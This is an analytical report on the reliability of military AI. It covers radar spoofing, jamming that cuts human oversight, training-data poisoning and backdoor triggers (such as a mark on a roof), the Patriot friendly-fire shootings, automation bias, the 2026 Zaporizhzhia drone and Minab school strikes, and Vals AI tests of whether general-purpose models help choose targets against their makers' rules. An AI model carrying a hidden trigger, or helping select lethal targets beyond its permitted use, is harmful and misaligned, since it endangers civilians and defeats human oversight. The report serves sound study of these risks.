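Radars and navigation receivers depend on signals that an enemy can imitate, or spoof. Zhang and colleagues simulated how corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes that return a strong echo, affect a system that finds vehicles in radar images. Its score on a standard accuracy measure fell from 57% to 32% with reflectors on the vehicles, but didn't change when they scattered the reflectors at random. After they retrained the system on images with reflectors, its score rose to 56%, so the trick would stop working soon after someone noticed it. Transmitters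 that insert false objects into a radar image could be more effective, but the enemy would have to track the radar very accurately. This evidence comes from simulation and analysis, not combat.

Jamming can make a system more dangerous without affecting its classifier, because it cuts off the person who could correct its errors. Suppose a drone's software locks on to the wrong vehicle on 5% of flights, and pilots catch four out of five of these errors. The drone then attacks the wrong vehicle on 1% of flights. If jamming cuts the link every time, the rate rises to 5%. ARI, a US advocacy group, points out in an April 2026 policy paper that lost communications are the strongest argument for autonomy but also prevent anyone from stepping in.

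The field evidence is much stronger for jamming than for the other methods, since jamming is a large part of the reason drones in Ukraine have terminal guidance. But this is evidence of lost links, and nobody knows how many wrong attacks have followed from them.

### Corrupted training data

An enemy can also interfere before a system reaches the front. Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the finished system makes errors that suit the attacker. ARI gives the example of a model that consistently mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. In a subtler version, called a backdoor, the model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain mark on a roof. The model passes ordinary tests because they won't include the mark.

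The risk of poisoned training data probably varies between systems. A military can control who labels its drone pictures, but a large language model learns from more text than anyone could check line by line. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that governments stage mock attacks on AI developers, but leaves open how to rehearse the poisoning of this early training data. Pictures from the front aren't safe either, because the enemy can choose what to place in view of the cameras. If engineers retrain a model every week on new footage, dummies and disguised trucks can end up in the training set with the wrong labels.

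There seems to be no public case of an enemy poisoning a weapon's training data. Such attacks may still have happened, because a successful one would look like an ordinary error.

### Predictable to whom?

Operators want to be able to predict what their system will do, but an enemy who can predict it too can exploit that behaviour. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking and illustrates it with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by nearly 10% within minutes. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader with market manipulation. The causes of the crash remain in dispute, but the trader may have exploited the predictable reactions of other firms' trading programs. Defenders might similarly exploit a drone that always flies straight at its target after locking on, because they would know where to aim.

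Predictable failures can therefore help an enemy, who could use smoke to exploit System B's weakness in fog. Militaries can try to keep such limits secret, but an enemy can still learn them by watching hundreds of attacks or examining a captured drone. Keeping the software secret made only a modest difference in the RAND test.

Making a system less predictable can also make it less accurate. Zhang and colleagues considered training several models on separate parts of the data, so that a military could switch models if the enemy stole one. When they tested three such models against an attacker with no inside knowledge, each was right only 10% to 12% of the time, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the input images in a secret way made attacks much less effective but reduced the classifier's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

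It is probably better to vary behaviour that operators don't depend on for safety. A drone could approach from a different direction each time while keeping strictly to the same permitted area and types of target. This would make the drone harder for the enemy to ambush, and its operators would still know what it might attack.

### The GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA has run two programmes on these attacks. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) sought defences against broad categories of attack, because existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks. DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's main products as a virtual testbed, a toolbox for defending and evaluating models, training materials, and a dataset for studying how physical patches perform in the real world. By March 2024 the programme was winding down, and DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's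 AI office. At an online CSIS event, Turek called the defences state of the art, but DefenseScoop's article on the event gives no figure for how much they reduce an attacker's success.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) addresses a more basic gap. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI remained largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) sets out a 24-month plan for a team that attacks the military's own autonomous ground and air vehicles in realistic exercises. The team would also study combinations of attacks, which researchers have explored less than single ones. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, one nine-month stage was to include four exercises, with repeated tests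 on unmanned ground vehicles. No results seem to be public yet.

### The cycle of adaptation in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides adopted terminal guidance largely in response to jamming. The new paint on Russian warships appeared at about the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the ability to change software quickly can affect battlefield results within months. It argues that military AI models need to change in days or hours, although armies buy the vehicles and aircraft that carry them over decades.

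A model's useful life depends on how soon the enemy finds a countermeasure, and there don't seem to be good public figures on how long that takes in Ukraine. How long the model then stays compromised depends on how quickly its owners notice and respond. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks, sending out a software update takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. They give no typical time for noticing the problem, because that depends on luck and on how often someone checks.

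The slowest step in countering a new enemy trick may well be noticing it. A drone that misses a hidden vehicle leaves little evidence of why, and its operators may blame jamming or bad weather. Suppose the enemy introduces a new trick every 60 days, and its opponent needs 30 days to notice it and another 10 to fix the problem. The system is then compromised for 40 days out of every 60. Halving the time to notice would cut that by 15 days, compared with 5 for halving the repair time.

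### Human observers and extra sensors

People are easy to deceive too. Armies used camouflage and dummy tanks against human observers long before classifiers existed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that computed patterns for hiding objects threaten the US military less than academic research implies, partly because ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective. Many of those methods, including false radar signals, would also fool a human analyst.

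People and machines make different mistakes, which is a reason to use both. An analyst would probably notice a garish pattern on the roof of a Jeep, but only if they looked at the image. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues studied, people had time for a small share of the images and reviewed only the software's positive detections. They could catch a decoy that way, but they would miss a hidden vehicle because the software would not flag the image.

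Several types of sensor also make deception harder, since a printed pattern that fools a camera does nothing to a radar. How much they help depends on how the software combines them. Suppose the enemy can fool a camera half the time and a radar half the time, independently, whether it is hiding a vehicle or displaying a decoy:

| When the system raises an alarm | Real vehicle stays hidden | Decoy sets off an alarm |
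|---|---|---|
| Camera alone reports a target | 50% | 50% |
| Either sensor reports a target | 25% | 75% |
| Both sensors report a target | 75% | 25% |

A second sensor makes hiding harder if either sensor can trigger a detection, or makes decoys less effective if both must agree, but neither rule achieves both. A surveillance system might reasonably use the "either" rule, since a person can check its alarms, while a weapon that attacks by itself has more reason to require both sensors to agree.

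The enemy's chances of fooling each sensor may not be independent, though, because a full-size dummy with a metal skin and a heater inside could deceive a camera, a radar and an infrared sensor together. Such a dummy would cost far more than a printed sheet, so the extra sensors would still make deception more expensive. But the sensors also cost money and add weight, and a small attack drone may have room for only a camera.

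## Can a human supervisor stop a failing weapon in time?

Some errors will get past every sensor and classifier, whether or not an enemy caused them. The harm then depends on how much the weapon can do before a person notices the error and stops it.

### What determines damage potential

According to Scharre, a weapon's damage potential depends on its inherent hazard, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it has, how far it can travel and how long a person needs to correct it. Inherent hazard covers what the weapon carries and what it attacks. A 2,000-pound bomb is more dangerous than a taser, and a weapon that attacks people threatens civilians more than one that attacks only radars.

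Suppose a drone with six missiles starts to mistake civilian lorries for rocket launchers. It fires one missile every ten minutes, and its supervisor needs thirty minutes to recall it. Even if the supervisor notices the first wrong attack immediately, the drone attacks again after ten and twenty minutes, so it makes three wrong attacks before the recall takes effect. With only two missiles, it would make two. If the supervisor takes an extra half hour to notice, the drone fires all six missiles.

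The number of wrong attacks is roughly T/t or m, whichever is smaller, where T is the time from failure to correction, t is the time between attacks and m is the number of missiles. A drone that carries six missiles and attacks once a minute would fire them all long before a thirty-minute recall took effect. The formula assumes that every attack after the failure is wrong. A fault that affects only one attack in three would do less harm per hour, but the supervisor would probably take longer to notice it.

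Scharre compares four anti-radar weapons that could all use the same seeker, the part that recognises a radar and steers towards it. Two of the weapons exist and two are hypothetical:

| Weapon | How it finds a target | What happens if the seeker mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | Flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen | It can hit one wrong target near that radar, and the operator can stop firing more |
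| Harpy, a loitering munition | Searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours | It can hit one wrong target anywhere in the area, and the operator may be unable to recall others already in the air |
| Drone that asks permission (hypothetical) | Searches a wide area and sends a person the target data before each attack | The person can refuse, or stop all further attacks after one mistake |
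| Drone that doesn't ask (hypothetical) | Searches for perhaps 8 to 24 hours with several missiles | It can keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

A longer search also makes the first mistake more likely. If the seeker has a 1% chance of mistaking any friendly radar for an enemy one, a HARM that passes one friendly radar has a 1% chance of attacking it. A Harpy that passes twenty has an 18% chance of attacking one of them, if the errors are independent. The seeker is equally accurate in both weapons, so testing it alone wouldn't reveal the difference in risk.

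### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows how supervision can fail in combat. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at hostile ones. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers wrote its classification criteria by hand, so its failures are evidence about supervision rather than machine learning.

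During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The official account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have.

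The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its IFF had lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through another battery and couldn't see the wider air traffic. Their screen showed the Tornado as a missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both people in the Tornado.

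The crew had followed their rules of engagement. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders then had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance afterwards, describes how the second shooting happened anyway, on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor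 found no missile, and its seeker probably locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

Accounts of the launch differ. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study, according to which the operator approved a recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". In both accounts, nobody confirmed that the missile was real before a launcher fired.

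### Small error rates and millions of encounters

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. In a study of military software accidents, Ding (2024) counts three of 12 by including an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar. The other nine engagements were against real ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight successful and the ninth probably successful.

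Patriot's error rate is very low if it is measured against every chance to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. The coalition had about 60 batteries and flew 41,000 sorties, so if every battery had observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million such chances. Two shootings would then be fewer than one error per million chances. The true number of chances is unknown, though the Board also put it in the millions.

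An error rate of one in a million is therefore not low enough for a campaign of this size. On the same assumptions, the error rate would have to be about one in 50 million to give a 95% chance of shooting down no friendly aircraft. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

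Scharre nevertheless thinks people limited the damage by stopping the system after each shooting. The conditions behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred, and a Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down many more aircraft. This is plausible, but nobody can test it. The first correction also failed to prevent the second shooting ten days later. After that, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

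### Why supervisors miss errors

According to Scharre, an Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot units. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, as the crew that fired on the Tornado did, and errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

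Making the machine more accurate can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time and its operators catch 80% of the errors, so that 1% of its decisions are uncaught errors. If engineers then reduce the error rate to 1%, but the operators relax and catch only 20% of the errors, uncaught errors fall only slightly, to 0.8% of decisions, even though the system is wrong one-fifth as often.

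Frequent false alarms can also lead supervisors to approve out of habit. In Military Times, the engineer Mikey Dickerson gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. It often stopped with obscure error messages, and operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day. They did the same when the machine really was malfunctioning. Six patients received overdoses, and three died.

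Even supervisors who don't overtrust the machine may lose situational awareness, their understanding of what is happening around them and what the system is doing. Hawley argues that people who watch a machine are slower to notice a problem than people who operate it, and then need time to work out what is happening before they can act. A general asked the Army's researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to demand such sustained vigilance.

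A person who takes over control can also introduce new errors. Scharre describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which ice disabled the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots identified the sensor problem within eleven seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died.

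### What recent experiments found

Recent experiments suggest that soldiers don't always defer to software. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and they compared the results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to accept mistaken advice from the algorithm, according to Defense One (2026).

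The cadets had studied AI and scored nearly twice as high as the public on a test of AI knowledge, so training may explain the difference. But they differed from the public in other ways, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the cause. Respondents took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, with no lives at stake.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real conditions by rebuilding the interface and functions of a military targeting system. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They showed algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to follow a machine's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), one of the researchers reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the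 information came from human intelligence officers. The researcher also argues that claims about automation bias in targeting often lack evidence.

Reluctance to approve strikes doesn't show that people can tell good proposals from bad ones. An officer who rejects half of all proposals at random will stop half the wrong attacks, but also half the right ones. Adding explanations to the software's advice made the Israeli participants less averse to it. That helps when the advice is right, but a persuasive explanation for wrong advice could get more people killed.

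Evidence from civilian work also suggests that the problem varies. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, whereas many of the nine tested paid online workers who had little reason to check carefully. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites some experiments in which people relied on automation more when rushed and others in which they relied on it less.

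So not every officer approves whatever the software proposes. But a short experiment can't reproduce the condition that worries Hawley most, a month of quiet shifts in which the system is nearly always right.

### When a person helps

Distrusting a machine can kill people too. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* reported that an Iranian airliner was descending towards them, and the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people rejecting a correct output. Ding puts more blame on the display, which didn't show whether an aircraft was gaining or losing height. Operators had to work that out by comparing altitude readings during combat, and they had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. If Ding is right,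 the crew may have misread the correct information rather than distrusted it.

The best-known case of a person correctly overruling a machine is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

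Scharre also describes a less famous case from the 1999 Kosovo war. The crew of an American F-15E were steering a missile towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the missile's camera became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field.

| | Petrov | F-15E crew | Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado |
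|---|---|---|---|
| What they were told | Five American missiles are coming | There is an enemy radar at these coordinates | A missile is coming towards you |
| What else they had to go on | An idea of what a real first strike would look like | A live picture of the target | No IFF reply and little information from other units |
| Time to decide | Minutes | Seconds | About a minute |
| Cost of wrongly holding back | A delayed warning of nuclear attack | An enemy radar survives | The missile may hit the battery |

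The F-15E crew had the least time and still prevented the attack, so time isn't the only factor. They were steering the missile themselves, could see the target and had a harmless way to abort. Petrov had no such view, but he had a reason to doubt the alarm that was independent of the warning system. The Patriot crew's only other check was the IFF signal, and its failure seemed to confirm the computer's mistake.

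Petrov's case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. He could have been wrong, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack. People also remember him because he was right, and they would judge an officer who dismissed a real warning for an equally sensible reason very differently.

### Supervision at high tempo

The case against relying on supervisors is strongest when attacks come quickly. Several ballistic missiles may arrive together, and a crew that checks each one may be too late to stop any. Hawley, despite his criticism of Patriot, accepts that such attacks require a high degree of automation.

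Targeting software creates a similar problem on a longer timescale. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the American admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision about what to shoot, but that AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds. Both claims may be true, but the human decision also takes time. If software proposed 60 targets an hour and a proper check took ten minutes, ten people would have to be checking at all times. Two people could spend only two minutes on each target.

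Speed can also hide alternatives, because the software may remove options before the commander sees them, according to an article in War on the Rocks (2026). A commander could then examine every proposal carefully and still not know what was missing. The article distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. It attributes the problem to institutions that reward speed over deliberation, so better software alone wouldn't solve it.

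Those who think supervision can work reply that the 2003 failures had specific causes that militaries can fix. Crews can train with false tracks and misleading alarms, and displays can show what a supervisor needs to know. Weapons can have slower modes for situations where waiting is safe. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over Patriot, with new software, displays and training to support it.

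Army crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the system's classifications. According to Brookings, they can engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire, but they typically engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the F/A-18 incident began with the false detection of a ballistic missile, so the same errors could still lead crews to engage a friendly aircraft in automatic mode.

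Hawley doubted that the new training went far enough. As of 2017, the Army had not lengthened it much, and crews still changed jobs before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode. Ding adds that operators often get to try a system only when its design is nearly finished and a confusing display is expensive to fix. Training then has to make up for problems that the designers could have avoided.

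Giving the operator a manageable task also helps. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, automatically marks zones around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. According to Scharre, a person then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft are in the way. The operator has more time for this check because they don't have to track every aircraft or aim the gun.

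Slower modes are more practical for some weapons than for others. A crew that waits to see whether a missile is real may die if it is. An uncrewed drone can wait or move closer for a better look, and if that proves a mistake, its owners lose only a machine. Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses study, recommends this sort of "tactical patience". But it doesn't help a base under heavy missile attack, and an enemy who knows that a defender's slower mode is safer can force the defender out of it by firing enough missiles at once.

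## What have recent wars, exercises and tests shown?

The Patriot shootings of 2003 involved hand-written software, and the British government published its investigation of one of them. Machine-learning systems have a shorter combat record, and governments have been less open about it. In the two best-known cases, both from 2026, a Russian drone killed three people in Ukraine and American missiles hit a school in Iran. The software played a very different part in each case.

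### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

Russia has been testing a version of its cheap Molniya attack drone that finishes its attack without an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, explains how Ukrainian experts believe it works. An operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and it can use stored pictures of the terrain to stay on course. As it gets close, its software looks for a kind of object it has been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank, and picks one to attack. Most guidance software in this war only follows a target that a pilot has already chosen.

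On 6 July 2026, about six of these drones flew together towards Zaporizhzhia without sending any radio signals. According to The Insider, one of them failed to get around a building near a petrol station and exploded before reaching its target. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

The evidence for autonomy comes from the wreckage. Investigators found cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. They also found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robotics that costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. The computer's contents were unencrypted, so the investigators could see the stored terrain data and the code listing which types of target to attack. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killed civilians.

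The code is the most important part of this evidence. The missing antennas mean nobody could steer the drone or call it back, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. They showed reporters two other drones of the same kind, and the reporters photographed the computer inside each, but the New York Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

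If the Ukrainian account is right, the operators sent the drone to a petrol station, where they could expect civilians to be, and it failed to avoid a building and crashed on its way to the propane tanks. In that case, the software didn't mistake civilians for soldiers, and a more accurate target recogniser wouldn't have saved anyone. A direct hit on a tank might have killed more people. A test of target recognition wouldn't cover the drone's ability to avoid buildings.

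### The school in Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign. The fullest account is Bloomberg's September report, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. It gives a death toll of more than 150, including at least 123 children.

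Other counts of the dead differ. Amnesty International reported 156, including 120 children, using Iranian data that nobody could independently verify, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. Iran puts the toll at at least 168, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Vision of Humanity gives 175.

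The US military used the Maven Smart System to prepare its list of targets. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, also expected the system to warn them about old or contradictory intelligence. Bloomberg couldn't establish why they expected this.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. Commercial satellite pictures show that walls and separate entrances had divided it from the base by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows bright paint, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. People reviewed the building again in later years but didn't correct the entry, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

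Planners then had very little time because the administration wanted an overwhelming first blow. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. With Maven, much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes instead of hours. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. A review wasn't mandatory, and it's unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

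The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite pictures that were about seven years old and didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because a picture from 2019 ought to show walls that were there in 2017. The pictures may have been older than that or too blurred, or the officials may not have recognised a school in them.

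Some facts about the Minab school strike are fairly secure. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran doesn't have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that the target entry was out of date.

The role of AI is much less certain. The officials blamed some staff for relying too much on Maven, but there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing suggests its software was at fault. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but this doesn't establish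 that Claude suggested the school.

Palantir's reply and the officials' account can both be true. Maven may have handled the entry as its designers intended, while its users relied on a check that it didn't perform. This would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias.

Faster software also can't reduce the share of bad entries in a database. If 1 in 200 entries were out of date, a day with 1,000 targets would include about five such sites, and faster sorting would leave staff less time to notice each one. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has caught some anomalies, but there is no public figure for how many it misses.

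UN investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, and that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump had said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

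The Pentagon's inquiry began in March. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials said the main report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to expect its release after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). In mid-November, a Pentagon official still declined to discuss the strike because of an ongoing investigation.

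### Hit rates in Ukraine

The evidence on terminal guidance in Ukraine is more favourable. Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%.

As a result, units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. This fits the hit rates fairly well, since the average number of drones per hit is 1 divided by the hit rate, or 6.7 at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. One company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. If a drone costs $500 (a made-up price) and the module adds $100, the cost per hit falls from about $3,300 to $800.

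The size of the improvement depends on which pilots are used for comparison. In 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units' hit rates had fallen to between 30% and 50%, mainly because of jamming, and that new pilots might manage only 10%, according to The Christian Science Monitor. A drone that hits 70% to 80% of the time therefore hits about 1.4 to 2.7 times as often as a typical unit's drones, and seven or eight times as often as a new pilot's. Guidance probably helps most where the pilot is inexperienced or the jamming is heavy.

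There are several reasons to treat the 70% to 80% figure as a rough estimate:

- It comes from a study based on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers, not from a controlled comparison. The makers want to sell drones. Breaking Defense (2025) notes that Bondar is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government.
- A success doesn't have to be a precise hit. CSIS adds that precision isn't very high, and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" and not at an exact point.
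- Few such drones existed at the time. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of about two million produced, which is 0.5%. If the best units got them first, part of the improvement came from the units.

AI guidance has become much more common since then. Trench Art reports that short-range drones began to use it on a large scale in 2025, and medium-range drones in 2026. Newer hit rates would be more useful, but neither side seems to have published any.

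The Ukrainian ministry's trial of guidance modules provides a partial check on CSIS's figure. РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reports that the drones were multirotors carrying at least 2 kilograms, and that the companies that passed were recommended for purchase. A module needed two hits in three attempts to pass, so one that hits with probability *p* on each attempt passes with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Six of the seven companies passed, which is about what would happen if every module hit 76% of the time, and that agrees with CSIS's figure. But the sample is small. If every module hit only 60% of the time, at least six companies would still pass in 23% of such trials.

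CSIS also reports that the range of automatic target recognition grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and that the software can recognise some decoys and camouflage that fool people. The models need a constant supply of new battlefield data to maintain this performance. As noted earlier, Rob Lee's more recent view is that automatic recognition still makes many errors. Both could be true, because following a truck that a pilot has picked is much easier than finding one.

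A hit rate also leaves out what happened to the drones that missed, so it doesn't measure the danger they pose to civilians. If 25% of drones miss, the hit rate is the same whether they all crash in empty fields or some hit an ambulance.

### The exercise at Fort Irwin

Guidance that works in Ukraine may not work as well for an army that fights differently. In July 2026 the US Army held Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert, to test drones, AI and new command systems in near-combat conditions. More than 8,500 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division took part, according to the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Коммерсантъ's *Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026) gives the number as 9,700, possibly because that figure includes allied troops.

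Much of the equipment worked. Reconnaissance teams could see further than before and strike targets without leaving cover. In some units, one operator used software to fly several drones as a group. A captain whose unit used 11 drones was pleased to be able to watch the area continuously.

The failures that journalists described were mostly physical:

| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Heat of about 40°C | Servers and some drones overheated, and soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over the equipment |
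| Batteries | Some drained or stopped working |
| Hills and jamming | Drones lost their video or control links |
| Wind | Gusts blew drones off course, and wind also shortened their range |
| Weight | One drone kit weighed 13.6 kilograms, so soldiers left batteries and transport cases behind |

Digital maps were also sometimes unavailable, and an augmented-reality headset that cost the Pentagon about $100 million to develop disappointed its users. None of these accounts describes a machine-learning system misidentifying a target.

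The learned software may still have made mistakes that nobody noticed. A missed vehicle is much harder to spot than a soldier cooling a server with a wet T-shirt, because someone has to compare the software's output with what was really there. Tests do reveal software faults, as when drone boats stalled in 2025, but a stalled boat is also easy to notice.

The physical failures matter because they can stop the software from working. Even a perfect classifier can't detect anything if its server has overheated. Losing the video link, like jamming, also prevents the operator from correcting the drone. The comparison with Ukraine is limited because Ukrainian drone crews often work from prepared positions and know roughly where the enemy is, while the American units had to carry everything with them. A system's hit rate in one army may therefore be a poor guide to its hit rate in another.

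### The Vals tests of general-purpose models

A laboratory, unlike an army, can publish every error. In November 2026, the San Francisco evaluation company Vals AI tested whether general-purpose AI models would help choose targets, and which targets they would choose. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the results. None of the models was designed to help choose targets, and their makers' rules forbid this use.

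Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models from eight developers in three settings. In the first, the models marked targets in drone images, most of which were synthetic. To make these, the researchers built a 3D model of an invented battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics, and took pictures of it from almost 200 camera positions. In the second, the models reported whether people were visible in a drone's pictures. Each time a model reported people, it received a picture of the same place after a strike. In the third, the models marked military targets in real satellite pictures of Minab from 2024 and 2025.

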